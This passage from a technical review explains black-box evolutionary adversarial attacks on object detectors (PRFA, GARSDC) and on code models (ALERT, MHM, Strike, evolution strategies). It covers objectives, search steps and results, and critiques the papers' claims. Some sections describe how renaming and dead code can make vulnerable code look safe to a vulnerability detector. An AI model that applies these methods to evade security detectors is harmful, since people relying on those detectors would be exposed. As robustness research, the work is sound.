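- It changes up to four squares per query at the start, and later only one.
- It reverses the sign of the noise in half of each square. If the left half makes pixels brighter, the right half makes them darker. The idea is that the detector may then split one object into several boxes.

On Faster R-CNN, Square Attack alone caused most of the drop in mAP, from 0.52 on clean images to 0.28. Searching only near objects lowered it to 0.26. Adding the sign flip to this restricted search gave 0.24, and adding the parallel squares instead gave 0.22. With all three changes, mAP fell to 0.21 and the average number of queries fell from 3,787 to 3,331.

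The main experiment used the first 100 images of the COCO validation set, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale) and at most 4,000 queries per image. Liang and colleagues also tested natural evolution strategies (NES). The table shows mAP after each attack. ATSS and FCOS are two more convolutional detectors.

| Detector | Clean | NES | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
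| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

NES hardly affected any of the detectors, although it used almost its entire query budget. It probably needs far more than 4,000 samples to estimate a useful gradient over so many values. Square Attack, with the same budget, cut mAP by about half. For an attacker with few queries, changing one compact area at a time matters more here than combining the samples in a sophisticated way.

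PRFA clearly beat Square Attack on Faster R-CNN and beat it by a small margin on ATSS and YOLOv3, but Square Attack did slightly better on FCOS. The Evaporate Attack had much more success against YOLOv3 than against Faster R-CNN, whereas PRFA cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 59% and YOLOv3's by 47%. Which detector looks more robust therefore depends on the attack and on the definition of success.

### GARSDC's objective

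GARSDC stands for "genetic algorithm with random subset selection and divide-and-conquer". Siyuan Liang is the first author of both the PRFA and GARSDC papers.

To keep replacement boxes from taking over, Liang and colleagues gave GARSDC two objectives, to weaken the true positives and to protect the false positives. Both use the class margin from the previous section, written here as *m*(*p*) for a box *p*. It is negative as long as the box's own class is in the lead. Let *f*_tp be the sum of *m*(*p*) over all correct boxes and *f*_fp the sum over all false boxes. GARSDC then minimises

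*F* = *w*₁ × (−*f*_tp) + *w*₂ × *f*_fp, with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5,

under an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Making *f*_tp large gives correct boxes the wrong label. Making *f*_fp small means that the false boxes keep their labels with more certainty. Liang and colleagues minimise *F* but describe the genetic algorithm as maximising fitness, so it is simplest to take fitness as −*F*, which is half of (*f*_tp − *f*_fp).

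For example, a detector finds a real dog and also reports a cushion as a dog. The table gives each box's score for "dog" and its highest score for any other class.

| Image | Real dog | Cushion | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 and 0.15 | 0.55 and 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Candidate A | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.55 and 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Candidate B | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.15 | 0.15 |

For candidate B, the margins are −0.30 for the dog and −0.60 for the cushion, so the fitness is 0.5 × (−0.30 + 0.60) = 0.15. GARSDC ranks B above A, even though A weakens the detection of the real dog more. EvoAttack would select A if both boxes were above its threshold, because A's confidences add up to 1.05 and B's to 1.35.

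B is better for lowering mAP, because the false box now has a higher confidence than the correct one, but it is worse for hiding the dog. GARSDC gets good mAP results partly because its objective matches the measure in this way.

The objective also assumes that the attacker knows a lot. The attacker needs the true labels and positions of objects to separate correct boxes from false ones. Liang and colleagues take these from COCO, and a real attacker could annotate a few images by hand. The margin also requires the score of the best competing class for every box, but many detectors return only the top class and its score. PRFA's formula has the same term, although the paper describes the detector's output as boxes with top scores only.

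### How GARSDC narrows the search

The attack begins with surrogate detectors, which stand in for the target. Liang and colleagues looked at more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% use a feature-extracting network (a "backbone") from the ResNet family. Perturbations transferred well between detectors with similar backbones, and those made on ResNet-based detectors also worked against most other detectors.

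GARSDC's population has only two members, both produced by the same gradient attack on different surrogate detectors. One surrogate is Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone, and the other is SSD with an older backbone, VGG16. ResNet has shortcuts that skip layers and VGG16 does not, so the two perturbations should differ. Each gradient attack runs for about 20 steps, because longer runs fitted the surrogate too closely and transferred less well. These attacks don't count as queries because they run on the surrogates.

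GARSDC then searches one patch of the image at a time, much as Square Attack does. The first patches cover 5% of the image, which is a square with sides of about 124 pixels in a 640 × 480 image. GARSDC halves the patch area after 20, 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 queries, so the final squares have sides of about 22 pixels.

To judge a patch, GARSDC multiplies the margin of every box by the overlap between the box and the patch:

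*f*(patch) = sum over all boxes of *m*(*p*) × IoU(*p*, patch).

It calculates this separately for the correct boxes and the false boxes, and the fitness of the patch is

*S*(patch) = min(−*f*_tp(patch), *f*_fp(patch)).

Before they add the weights, Liang and colleagues use the same notation for the objective over the whole image, where it means that both quantities should be as small as possible. A patch that touches no box gets a value of zero, and GARSDC discards it.

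The IoU depends strongly on the size of the object. A 50 × 50 pixel patch inside a 100 × 100 box has an IoU of 0.25 with the box, so a quarter of the margin counts. Inside a 400 × 400 box, the same patch has an IoU of less than 0.02, so the object has almost no influence on the patch's value.

The last, divide-and-conquer step splits the patch into four parts and compares the two candidates on each part separately. The worse candidate takes values from the better one at a crossover rate of 0.8, then mutates at a rate of 0.3. GARSDC merges the updated parts, searches the merged set again and keeps the best result.

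Comparing candidates part by part helps when their noise is effective in different places. Suppose one candidate has effective noise over a dog's head and the other over its legs. Comparing whole images would only show which candidate is better overall, while comparing parts lets each candidate pass on its useful noise.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for this step. It says that the value of the set the algorithm finds is at least

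(1 − e^(−γ)) × max(α/*i*, γ′/*z*) × the best possible value,

where *i* is the number of parts, *z* is the number of pixel values the search may select, and α, γ and γ′ measure how regularly the objective behaves. In the ideal case all three equal 1. With four parts and a *z* of at least four, the guarantee is then 0.63 × 0.25, or about 16% of the optimum. It also requires an objective that never gets worse when the search adds another pixel value to the selection. Detectors don't behave like that in general, so the experiments are the better evidence.

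### Results on six detectors

Liang and colleagues used the same set-up as for PRFA, with part of the COCO validation set and up to 4,000 queries per image. Each cell gives mAP after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Detector | Clean | Square Attack | PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,505) | 0.20 (3,500) | 0.04 (1,837) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 (3,578) | 0.23 (3,395) | 0.15 (3,106) |
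| GFL | 0.59 | 0.33 (3,751) | 0.31 (3,570) | 0.16 (1,838) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 (3,591) | 0.25 (3,697) | 0.12 (2,817) |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.32 (3,502) | 0.31 (3,220) | 0.23 (2,691) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.45 (3,957) | 0.41 (3,925) | 0.28 (2,938) |

GARSDC produces the lowest mAP and uses the fewest queries on all six. On average, mAP is 0.29 after PRFA and 0.16 after GARSDC.

Liang and colleagues claim in their abstract that GARSDC reduces queries "by about 1000 times", but the table shows a reduction of about 1,000 queries, from an average of 3,551 to 2,538, or 29%. Because the search stops at 4,000 queries, these averages understate how many it would take to succeed on every image. PRFA averaged 3,925 queries on DetectoRS, so it reached or nearly reached the limit on most images.

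GARSDC's gains over PRFA varied by detector. On ATSS, it almost eliminated correct detections using about half as many queries as PRFA, but on FCOS it saved fewer than 300 queries. Liang and colleagues suggest that the starting perturbation made on a ResNet-based surrogate transferred especially well to ATSS. DetectoRS kept the highest mAP. They think an unusual type of convolution in its network may be the reason, but they did not test this.

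The GARSDC paper's results for Square Attack and PRFA on ATSS and FCOS are identical to those in the PRFA paper. However, the PRFA paper lists ResNet50 as the backbone of FCOS, while the GARSDC paper lists ResNeXt101, a larger network. If the older results come from a different version of FCOS, the comparison on that detector is unfair to either GARSDC or the older attacks.

Liang and colleagues write that GARSDC improves on PRFA mainly for small and medium-sized objects, which is true in relative terms. Averaged over the six detectors, mAP after GARSDC is 58% lower than after PRFA for small objects and 33% lower for large ones. The absolute difference is greater for large objects (15 points, compared with 9 for small ones) because the mAP for small objects was already low. Liang and colleagues attribute the relative gain to the division into small search areas. The IoU weighting could also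 contribute, since it gives small objects more influence on a patch's fitness.

### Which parts of GARSDC made the difference

PRFA and Square Attack had no surrogates in that comparison, so the table cannot show whether GARSDC did better because of its genetic algorithm or because it started from perturbations made on surrogate models. Liang and colleagues tested this on GFL and YOLOX by adding GARSDC's parts one at a time. "One surrogate" means that the attack started from a perturbation made on a ResNet-based detector.

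| Search method | Start | GFL | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | No surrogate | 0.31 (3,571) | 0.31 (3,220) |
| PRFA with GARSDC's objective | No surrogate | 0.27 (3,604) | 0.28 (3,109) |
| PRFA | One surrogate | 0.21 (3,359) | 0.31 (3,175) |
| Genetic algorithm on the whole image | One surrogate | 0.25 (3,401) | 0.42 (3,600) |
| Genetic algorithm on random patches | One surrogate | 0.20 (3,133) | 0.29 (3,201) |
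| The same, with patches split into parts | One surrogate | 0.18 (3,037) | 0.31 (3,170) |
| Full GARSDC | Two surrogates | 0.16 (1,838) | 0.23 (2,691) |

The plain genetic algorithm did worse than PRFA from the same kind of start, by 4 mAP points on GFL and 11 on YOLOX. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the whole image being too large a space for it to search. Restricting the genetic algorithm to random patches lowered mAP by a further 5 points on GFL and 13 on YOLOX. Square Attack and PRFA also work on small areas, so the most important improvement to the search was already used in random search.

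Splitting the patches lowered mAP by 2 points on GFL but raised it by 2 on YOLOX, with slightly fewer queries on both. Differences this small could be due to chance on a small set of images, and the paper gives no error margins for them.

Rewarding false boxes helped more consistently. When PRFA used GARSDC's objective, mAP was 4 points lower on GFL and 3 lower on YOLOX, with almost no change in the number of queries.

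On GFL, the surrogate start mattered most. It lowered PRFA's mAP from 0.31 to 0.21, which is 10 of the 15 points between ordinary PRFA and full GARSDC. On YOLOX, the same start did not change PRFA's mAP. YOLOX has a backbone of its own design, so a perturbation made on a ResNet-based detector may not transfer well to it.

The fairest comparison of the search methods is between PRFA and GARSDC when both start from one surrogate. On GFL, GARSDC is ahead by 3 points and uses 322 fewer queries. On YOLOX, both reach 0.31 and their query counts differ by five.

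The mixed start cut GARSDC's queries by 39% on GFL, from 3,037 to 1,838, and by 15% on YOLOX, from 3,170 to 2,691. It also lowered mAP by 2 points on GFL and 8 on YOLOX. Liang and colleagues credit the population's greater diversity, and crossover does need candidates that differ. With a population of two, however, the explanation may be simpler. Two surrogates give the attacker two chances to start from a perturbation that already nearly fools the victim, and the search on that image can then stop early.

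Starting PRFA from whichever of the two perturbations scored better on the victim could distinguish between these explanations, but the ablation does not include this test. It also does not report results for the surrogate perturbations without any search, so it is unclear how much of the final damage was present before the search began.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, use the term "memetic computing" for methods that combine a population with gradients or other local improvement. GARSDC is close to this, although it uses gradients only to prepare its starting point. The ablation supports the combination, but it's weak evidence for evolutionary search on its own, because the version that relied most on crossover and mutation over the whole image performed worst among those that started from a surrogate.

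### Newer detectors and newer attacks

Most of these results are for convolutional detectors from 2021 or earlier. Among the evolutionary attacks, only McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues' searched directly against a DETR-type detector. Liang and colleagues included DETR in the GARSDC paper only to test how well perturbations from surrogate models transfer.

Chan and Cheng cite an adversarial patch attack that uses differential evolution to design camouflage meant to fool both people and detectors.

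A more recent attack, PatchBandit, uses an evolution strategy for one part of the problem. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes how it optimises the position, texture and size of a patch within a fixed number of queries, using only the detector's scores. It combines three methods:

- Thompson sampling, which tries options in proportion to how likely each is to be the best, given the results so far;
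- NES updates;
- a rule that enlarges the patch depending on the progress of the attack.

NES barely worked in the PRFA experiments, but the task here is much easier for it. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values instead of a million or more. The patch is visible to people, but patch attacks usually allow any colour inside it, whereas the earlier test limited every change to 0.05.

PatchBandit tests its attack on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based detector YOLOS. In a small trial with printed patches, some still caused wrong detections from other viewpoints and on other objects. The EvoAttack and GARSDC experiments only fed altered image files directly to the detector. The three detectors used in PatchBandit are several years old, so the results do not show how well the attack would work against the latest YOLO models.

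Navaratnarajah and colleagues used a non-evolutionary attack against a YOLO model, Faster R-CNN and the transformer RT-DETR, a newer and faster relative of DETR. RT-DETR was the most robust overall, but one version of the attack, which receives only class labels while it runs, still had high success rates against it.

Square Attack and PRFA both improved when given a map of the pixels that matter for each detection. EvoAttack could use such a map in place of the detector's boxes, which might keep it from missing useful pixels outside them. The attacker would have to compute the map once for each image, and the extra queries would count toward the attack's total.

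Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of classes and look for whatever the user describes in words, such as "a red bicycle". Nguyen and colleagues include detectors with this kind of vision-language training in their evaluation of attacks, but none of the evolutionary attacks described here was tested on one.

EvoAttack's summed confidence would work unchanged on such a detector, as long as the detector returns scores. GARSDC's margin would be harder to use because it depends on the best competing class. If the user asks only for "dog", there is no competing class. If the user asks for "dog", "puppy" and "cat", the best competing class may be "puppy", and the search could count a change from "dog" to "puppy" as a success even though the detector still found the animal.

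## Changing a program without changing what it does

A program has no equivalent of faint noise, so attacks on code models use semantics-preserving transformations, edits that leave the program's behaviour the same. If the model's answer was right before such an edit and changes afterwards, the new answer is wrong.

Renaming variables was one of the first edits researchers tried. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body. For a Java function that sorts an array, code2vec predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. When they kept the original names and added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted "escape" with a confidence that rounded to 100%. Both attacks were targeted,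 meaning that they chose the wrong answers in advance. They used the model's gradients to find the variable names, but a black-box attack can make the same edits by trial and error.

### Three common edits

This C function adds up the numbers in an array and skips the negative ones:

```
int sum_valid(int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] < 0) continue;
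        sum += a[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

The next version does the same thing after three edits:

```
int sum_valid(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    int limit = n;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] < 0) { i++; continue; }
        total += a[i];
        i++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The variable `sum` is now `total` in all three places. The line that declares `limit` is dead code, since nothing uses the variable. A `while` loop replaces the `for` loop.

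In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 different edits of this kind in 28 publications. Renaming variables appears in 25 of those publications, adding dead code in 12, and turning `for` loops into `while` loops in nine. Less common edits include replacing a `switch` statement with a chain of `if` statements, splitting one declaration into several, and reordering statements that do not depend on each other.

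### What an attacker has to check

Yefet and colleagues limited themselves to renaming and dead code because they considered these safe without analysing the program. Even renaming has several traps, though:

- As in the earlier example of `total(prices)`, a new name must replace every use of the variable and must not clash with an existing name. It must also leave other variables alone, since two blocks of the same function can each have their own variable called `i`.
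- Reserved words differ between languages. A variable can be called `new` in C but not in Java.
- In C, a macro is a piece of text that the compiler pastes into the program before compiling it. If another file defines `ADD(x)` as `sum += x`, any function that uses `ADD` will fail to compile once the attacker renames `sum`.
- Some programs look up names as text while they run, which programmers call reflection. If a Python program reads a field with `getattr(order, "size")`, renaming the field breaks that line, because the old name is still inside the quotation marks.

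ALERT, a renaming attack that uses a genetic algorithm for part of its search, avoids most of these problems. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, it renames only local variables that the code snippet defines, and skips any that share a name with a field. The new names can't be reserved words or names that already occur in the snippet. These rules don't cover a macro defined in another file.

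Exchanging loops is riskier. In the example, `continue` skips the rest of the loop body, but the `for` loop still increments `i` afterwards. A careless conversion to `while` would put `i++` only at the end of the body, where `continue` would skip it, so the function would run forever at the first negative number.

Dead code can also break a program. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write dead code and other edits for an attack called Strike. Its checks reject inserted lines that assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere in the program. The line `int first = a[0];` would pass these checks, but if the array is empty, it reads memory outside the array. In Java, the same line would stop the program with an error.

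### How often the edits fail

Hort and colleagues took 39 edits from four publications that shared their code, applied them to C functions from real projects, and inspected up to 20 altered functions per edit by hand. For 23 of the edits, at least one function no longer behaved as before. One edit moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. A renaming tool overlooked assembly code (low-level machine instructions) inside C functions.

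This does not mean that 59% of altered programs are broken, because an edit that damages one function in 20 has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries. One of the four publications describes an attack on authorship attribution, but ALERT was not tested. Some of the edits probably failed because their designers had worked with simpler programs.

Duan and colleagues provide failure rates for individual edits. They checked Strike's final programs by analysing the code without running it:

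| Edit | Passed | Failed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Inserting dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Exchanging control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

Duan and colleagues also ran the programs for defect detection, a classification task. They used Juliet, a collection of C test programs with and without known vulnerabilities, and could compile and run about 88% of the cases. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of the altered programs gave the same result as the originals. A safe program passed if it gave the same output without errors, while a vulnerable one only had to show the same type of failure, so other changes in its behaviour could go unnoticed. When they counted only attacks that passed this test, Strike's success rate fell by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points and stayed above 96%.

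There is some doubt about which programs these were. Duan and colleagues list the same dataset sizes for Juliet, and the same CodeBERT accuracy on it (63.76%), as Yang and colleagues give for Devign, a different dataset taken from two open-source projects. This may just be an error in Duan and colleagues' table.

Researchers cannot test many attacks this way, because the usual datasets contain isolated functions without the rest of the program. For this reason, Duan and colleagues did not run the altered code in clone detection or summarisation. Yang and colleagues relied on ALERT's renaming rules and do not report compiling or running its output.

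*Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the renamings that several attacks tried on a C function containing the line `++queue->size`. Two of the attacks renamed `size`, one to `name` and the other to `address`. But `size` is a field of a data structure defined elsewhere, so the altered function would not compile unless that structure had a suitable field with the new name. Neither attempt fooled the model, so they did not inflate a success rate in this example.

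Other attacks do not aim to preserve behaviour. *CodeAttack* (2022) replaces pieces of code with variables and operators, and checks whether the result is still syntactically correct. The paper states that its snippets cannot be compiled and that it is concerned with how people understand code. But replacing an operator usually changes what a program does. If the task is to translate the program into another language, the translation should change too, so a correct translation of the altered program could count as a successful attack.

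### The size of the search space

Suppose a function has eight variables, and the attacker has 60 possible new names for each. Every variable can keep its name or take one of the 60, so there are

61⁸ ≈ 192 trillion

versions of the function, minus any in which two variables end up with the same name. At 1,000 queries per second, trying them all would take about 6,000 years.

For a program with 8 variables and 60 candidate names, trying every way of renaming one variable takes 8 × 60 = 480 queries. Trying every way of renaming exactly two takes 28 × 60² = 100,800. An attack therefore needs few queries if one new name is enough, and it needs a search algorithm only if several variables have to be renamed together. Letting the attacker also insert one unused variable as dead code, in any of ten places and with any of 60 names, makes the search space 601 times larger, counting the option of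 adding nothing.

There are far more possible altered images than altered programs. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, each of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image can move by up to 12 steps in either direction on the 0-to-255 scale, which gives 25 options per value. The number of possible images therefore has about 375,000 digits, compared with 15 digits for the number of programs.

But images are easier to search in one respect. Two nearly identical images usually get similar scores, so an attacker can make a small change in a promising direction and check the result. There is no name halfway between `buffer` and `queue`, and a similar-looking name may affect the model very differently. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) partly gets around this by using a neural network to turn each name into a list of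 numbers. The attack uses the results of earlier attempts to predict which numbers might correspond to a better name, then uses that prediction to select real names.

### Why the names should look natural

Renaming a variable can make a program look odd even though it still behaves the same. Yang and colleagues give the example of the C function `buffer_empty`, which has one variable, `buffer`. An earlier attack, MHM, renamed the variable `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. ALERT fooled the same model by renaming it `queue`.

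Yang and colleagues argue that attackers need natural names because people review code before accepting it. They cite a study of rejected changes to the software projects Eclipse and Mozilla, which found that 21.7% of the rejections were due to poor names or broken coding conventions.

How much naturalness matters depends on who sees the program. Yefet and colleagues describe a developer who gets malicious code past an automatic malware detector. If nobody reads the code, strange names are no disadvantage to the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) prioritizes more complex edits over naturalness.

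ALERT finds its names with a language model pre-trained on code, such as CodeBERT:

1. It splits a variable name into the fragments that the model works with. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. For each fragment, the model suggests replacements that fit the surrounding code.
3. ALERT joins the suggested fragments into new names, 60 for each place where the variable occurs.
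4. The model converts the old and new names into vectors, and ALERT keeps the 30 names whose vectors are most similar to the original's.
5. It combines the lists from all the places where the variable occurs, then removes duplicates and invalid names.

Reducing the names per variable from 60 to 30 leaves the function with eight variables about 853 billion versions, 225 times fewer than before. The filter therefore shrinks the search and makes the names more natural, but it may discard names that would have fooled the model.

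Yang and colleagues call ALERT a black-box attack, but it takes its replacement variable names from the same pre-trained model that the victim was built on. An attacker who doesn't know which model that was would have to guess or use a different one.

To find new variable names, Strike samples 256 programs, keeps the 32 least like the one under attack, and collects their variable names. For each variable in the attacked program, it then picks the 30 collected names most similar to the original.

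Names with similar vectors can have different meanings. Programmers use `min` and `max` in much the same contexts, so a language model may treat them as close. Renaming `max` to `min` leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but if a model then describes the function as finding the minimum, it makes an error that many human readers would also make.

### Measuring the change automatically

Researchers often use automatic measures in place of human judgement. Yang and colleagues report the share of variables the attack renamed. Zhang and colleagues count the replaced variables and measure how much the names changed in length. *CodeAttack* uses CodeBLEU, which compares two pieces of code by their word sequences, syntax trees and data flow (how values pass from one variable to another).

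None of these metrics shows whether behaviour has changed. In the function `sum_valid`, changing `i < n` to `i <= n` adds one character, so the edit distance (the number of single-character changes) is 1. CodeBLEU would stay high because almost all of the code still matches. But the function now reads past the end of the array. Renaming `sum` to `total` has an edit distance of 15 and doesn't change what the function does.

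They are also weak measures of naturalness. `buffer_empty` has only one variable, so renaming it to either `queue` or `qmp_async_cmd_handler` changes 100% of the variables. Name length would distinguish these two names, but not `queue` from a meaningless five-letter word.

### Human ratings

Yang and colleagues asked four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience to rate altered C functions. The researchers chose 100 functions of up to 200 tokens (words and symbols) that every attack in the study had altered successfully. Participants saw each original next to an altered version, with the changed names highlighted, but did not know which attack had produced it. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new names looked natural and preserved the original meaning.

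ALERT's examples received an average rating of 3.95. The paper gives MHM's average as 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results, both far below ALERT's. When MHM used ALERT's list of names, its ratings were only slightly lower than ALERT's, so the improvement came mainly from the list rather than the genetic algorithm.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar design to compare four attacks, including ALERT and their own MOAA, which evolves a set of adversarial examples for each program. Ten participants, each given tasks in programming languages that suited them, rated 400 pairs of original and altered code made from 100 snippets of at most 200 tokens. On the five-point scale, 5 meant a highly natural name that fitted the context, 3 a correct but less natural one, and 1 an incorrect, nonsensical or misleading one.

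For MOAA, Zhou and colleagues picked one example at random from each evolved set. This is a fair test of a typical example, but an attacker could choose the most natural one, so the ratings may understate what MOAA can do. The difference between names can be clear even in a tiny function. In `set_system_memory_map`, MOAA renamed the variable `mr` to `memory_map`, while the other three attacks renamed it to `dr`, `mm` and `fr`.

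Both studies included only short snippets on which every attack had succeeded. Programs that are harder to attack may need more renaming, which could make them look less natural.

Duan and colleagues also tested edits to a program's structure. Twelve people each rated 330 pairs for naturalness and similarity to the original, and their ratings agreed reasonably well. Strike scored high on naturalness despite its inserted lines and rewritten loops, and its similarity ratings were comparable to ALERT's. CODA, an attack that uses blocks of code from other programs, scored lower on both measures. In all three studies, people compared an altered program with its original. A code reviewer who sees only the altered version might miss a name that looks odd beside the original.

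## Evolutionary search against code models

An attacker with a list of permitted edits still has to choose which to combine. Published attacks choose them using random sampling, genetic algorithms, evolution strategies or particle swarms. Almost all of these attacks target classifiers, usually ones that detect vulnerable code.

### MHM

MHM, short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, is a renaming attack from 2020. It is not an evolutionary search, because it keeps only one altered program at a time and has no crossover. As Yang and colleagues describe it in their paper on ALERT, MHM repeats three steps:

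1. It picks a local variable.
2. It picks a new name at random from a large fixed collection.
3. It accepts or rejects the change, using the victim's label and confidence.

The last step comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a general method for exploring a large space by random walk. Its simplest form accepts every change that raises the score, and accepts a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. Suppose the score is 1 minus the victim's confidence in the correct label. A renaming that raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30 is always kept, and one that lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10 has a 50% chance of being kept. Accepting some bad changes lets the walk escape from a program that no single renaming can improve.

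MHM uses many queries because it tries variables and names blindly. ALERT first works out which variables matter.

### ALERT's greedy pass

ALERT starts with up to 30 natural-looking names for each variable. It then measures how much each variable contributes to the correct answer. For every place where the variable occurs, ALERT hides the name behind a placeholder and queries the victim:

importance of one occurrence = confidence with the original code − confidence with that occurrence hidden.

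The importance of a variable is the sum of the importance of its occurrences. Suppose a vulnerable C function has three local variables, and the victim model classifies it as "vulnerable" with a confidence of 0.90. Hiding the three occurrences of `buf` one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so `buf` has an importance of 0.12. `len` occurs once and has an importance of 0.08, while `pos` occurs twice, for a total of 0.03. ALERT therefore starts with `buf`, even though the most important single occurrence belongs to `len`.

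The greedy pass tries all the new names for `buf` and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, say `data`, which brings it to 0.75. With `data` in place, it does the same for `len` and keeps `size`, which brings the confidence to 0.62. Finally, it renames `pos` to `idx` and reaches 0.55. The victim model still labels the function "vulnerable", so the greedy pass has failed after about 97 queries: 90 for the names, six for the importance scores and one for the original.

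### ALERT's genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm runs only on programs that the greedy pass failed on. A candidate is a list of pairs, each with an original name and its replacement. Its fitness is the drop in the victim's confidence in the true label. The initial population has one candidate per variable, containing only the best renaming the greedy pass found for that variable.

| Candidate | `buf` | `len` | `pos` | Confidence | Fitness |
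|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `data` | unchanged | unchanged | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| B | unchanged | `size` | unchanged | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | unchanged | unchanged | `idx` | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| D, child of A and B | `data` | `size` | unchanged | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| E, mutation of D | `chunk` | `size` | unchanged | 0.48 | 0.42 |

ALERT produces each new candidate by crossover with probability 0.7, and otherwise by mutation. Crossover at a random cut point produces candidate D. Mutation renames one variable, using another name from that variable's list. In this example, it replaces `data` with `chunk`, and the attack succeeds.

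The greedy pass missed this solution because `chunk` alone lowered the confidence less than `data` did. It selected `data` before reaching `len` and did not revisit that choice.

Yang and colleagues generate 64 new candidates per generation and keep only the best, so the population stays the same size. The number of generations is five times the number of variables, with a minimum of ten. For the function above, that allows up to 960 further queries, about ten times as many as the greedy pass used.

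The genetic algorithm cannot help when a function has only one variable, because the greedy pass has already tried every name on the list and there is nothing to combine.

### What the genetic stage adds

Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models pre-trained on code, after training them for three classification tasks. They restricted MHM to ALERT's list of names, so the table compares search methods that choose from the same names. The original MHM can use any name in its collection and might succeed more often.

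| Task and victim | MHM | Greedy pass only | Full ALERT | Added by the genetic stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% | 4.20 points |
| Defect detection, GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% | 4.97 points |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% | 4.59 points |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% | 1.21 points |
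| Authorship, CodeBERT | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% | 5.50 points |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% | 14.68 points |

ALERT's greedy pass alone is 10.5 points ahead of MHM, and the genetic stage adds 5.9 points on average. The simpler greedy pass therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of ALERT's advantage over MHM.

The genetic algorithm only gets the hard programs. With GraphCodeBERT, it solves about 1% of them for clone detection and 28% for authorship attribution. The authorship result rests on few programs, though. All the authorship percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 109, so the gain of 14.68 points is probably 16 programs.

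The greedy pass alone used 83% fewer queries than MHM, while full ALERT used 50% fewer. The genetic stage therefore almost triples the number of queries, from about 17 to 50 for every 100 that MHM uses, and raises the average success rate from 38% to 44%. An attacker with a tight query limit might do better to skip the genetic stage and attack more programs instead.

The differences in success rate between tasks may be due as much to the victim models as to the attack. Before any attack, the defect detectors classified only 64% of functions correctly, while the clone detectors had 97% accuracy. ALERT's success rate counts only inputs that the victim originally classified correctly, but a model with 64% accuracy probably classifies many of those with low confidence, so a small change to the input is enough to flip its prediction.

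### An evolution strategy without crossover

In 2021, Ferretti and Saletta attacked a vulnerability detector using grammatical evolution, which builds candidates from the rules of a grammar. In *Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers*, Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti (2023) used a simpler method, an evolution strategy that relies on mutation alone.

Each individual is a whole C function. The search represents it as a list of the names in it, starting with the function's own name. In every generation, the best μ individuals produce λ children in total, and the children replace all the parents. With μ = 5 and λ = 20, for instance, each of the five best functions would have four mutated copies. The algorithm stores the best individual separately.

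Fitness is the probability the victim model assigns to the function being vulnerable, and lower is better. A probability below 0.5 changes the label, but Mercuri and colleagues aimed for 0.1 so that the result would be well below the threshold. The attack only makes vulnerable code look safe, not the reverse.

They tested four kinds of mutation:

- renaming with words from a list of about 450,000 English words;
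- renaming with words from a list of about 30, most of them related to security or memory, such as `buffer_overflow` and `out_of_bounds`;
- adding a block of harmless code that never runs, such as the body of `while (1==2)`;
- adding a block that never runs but would be a flaw if it did.

Mercuri and colleagues attacked a convolutional network trained to recognise memory-buffer errors, with a test set of 1,133 functions. They ran each experiment three times and reported success rates from the worst run. The mutation rate is the chance of changing each name or, for dead code, of adding a block.

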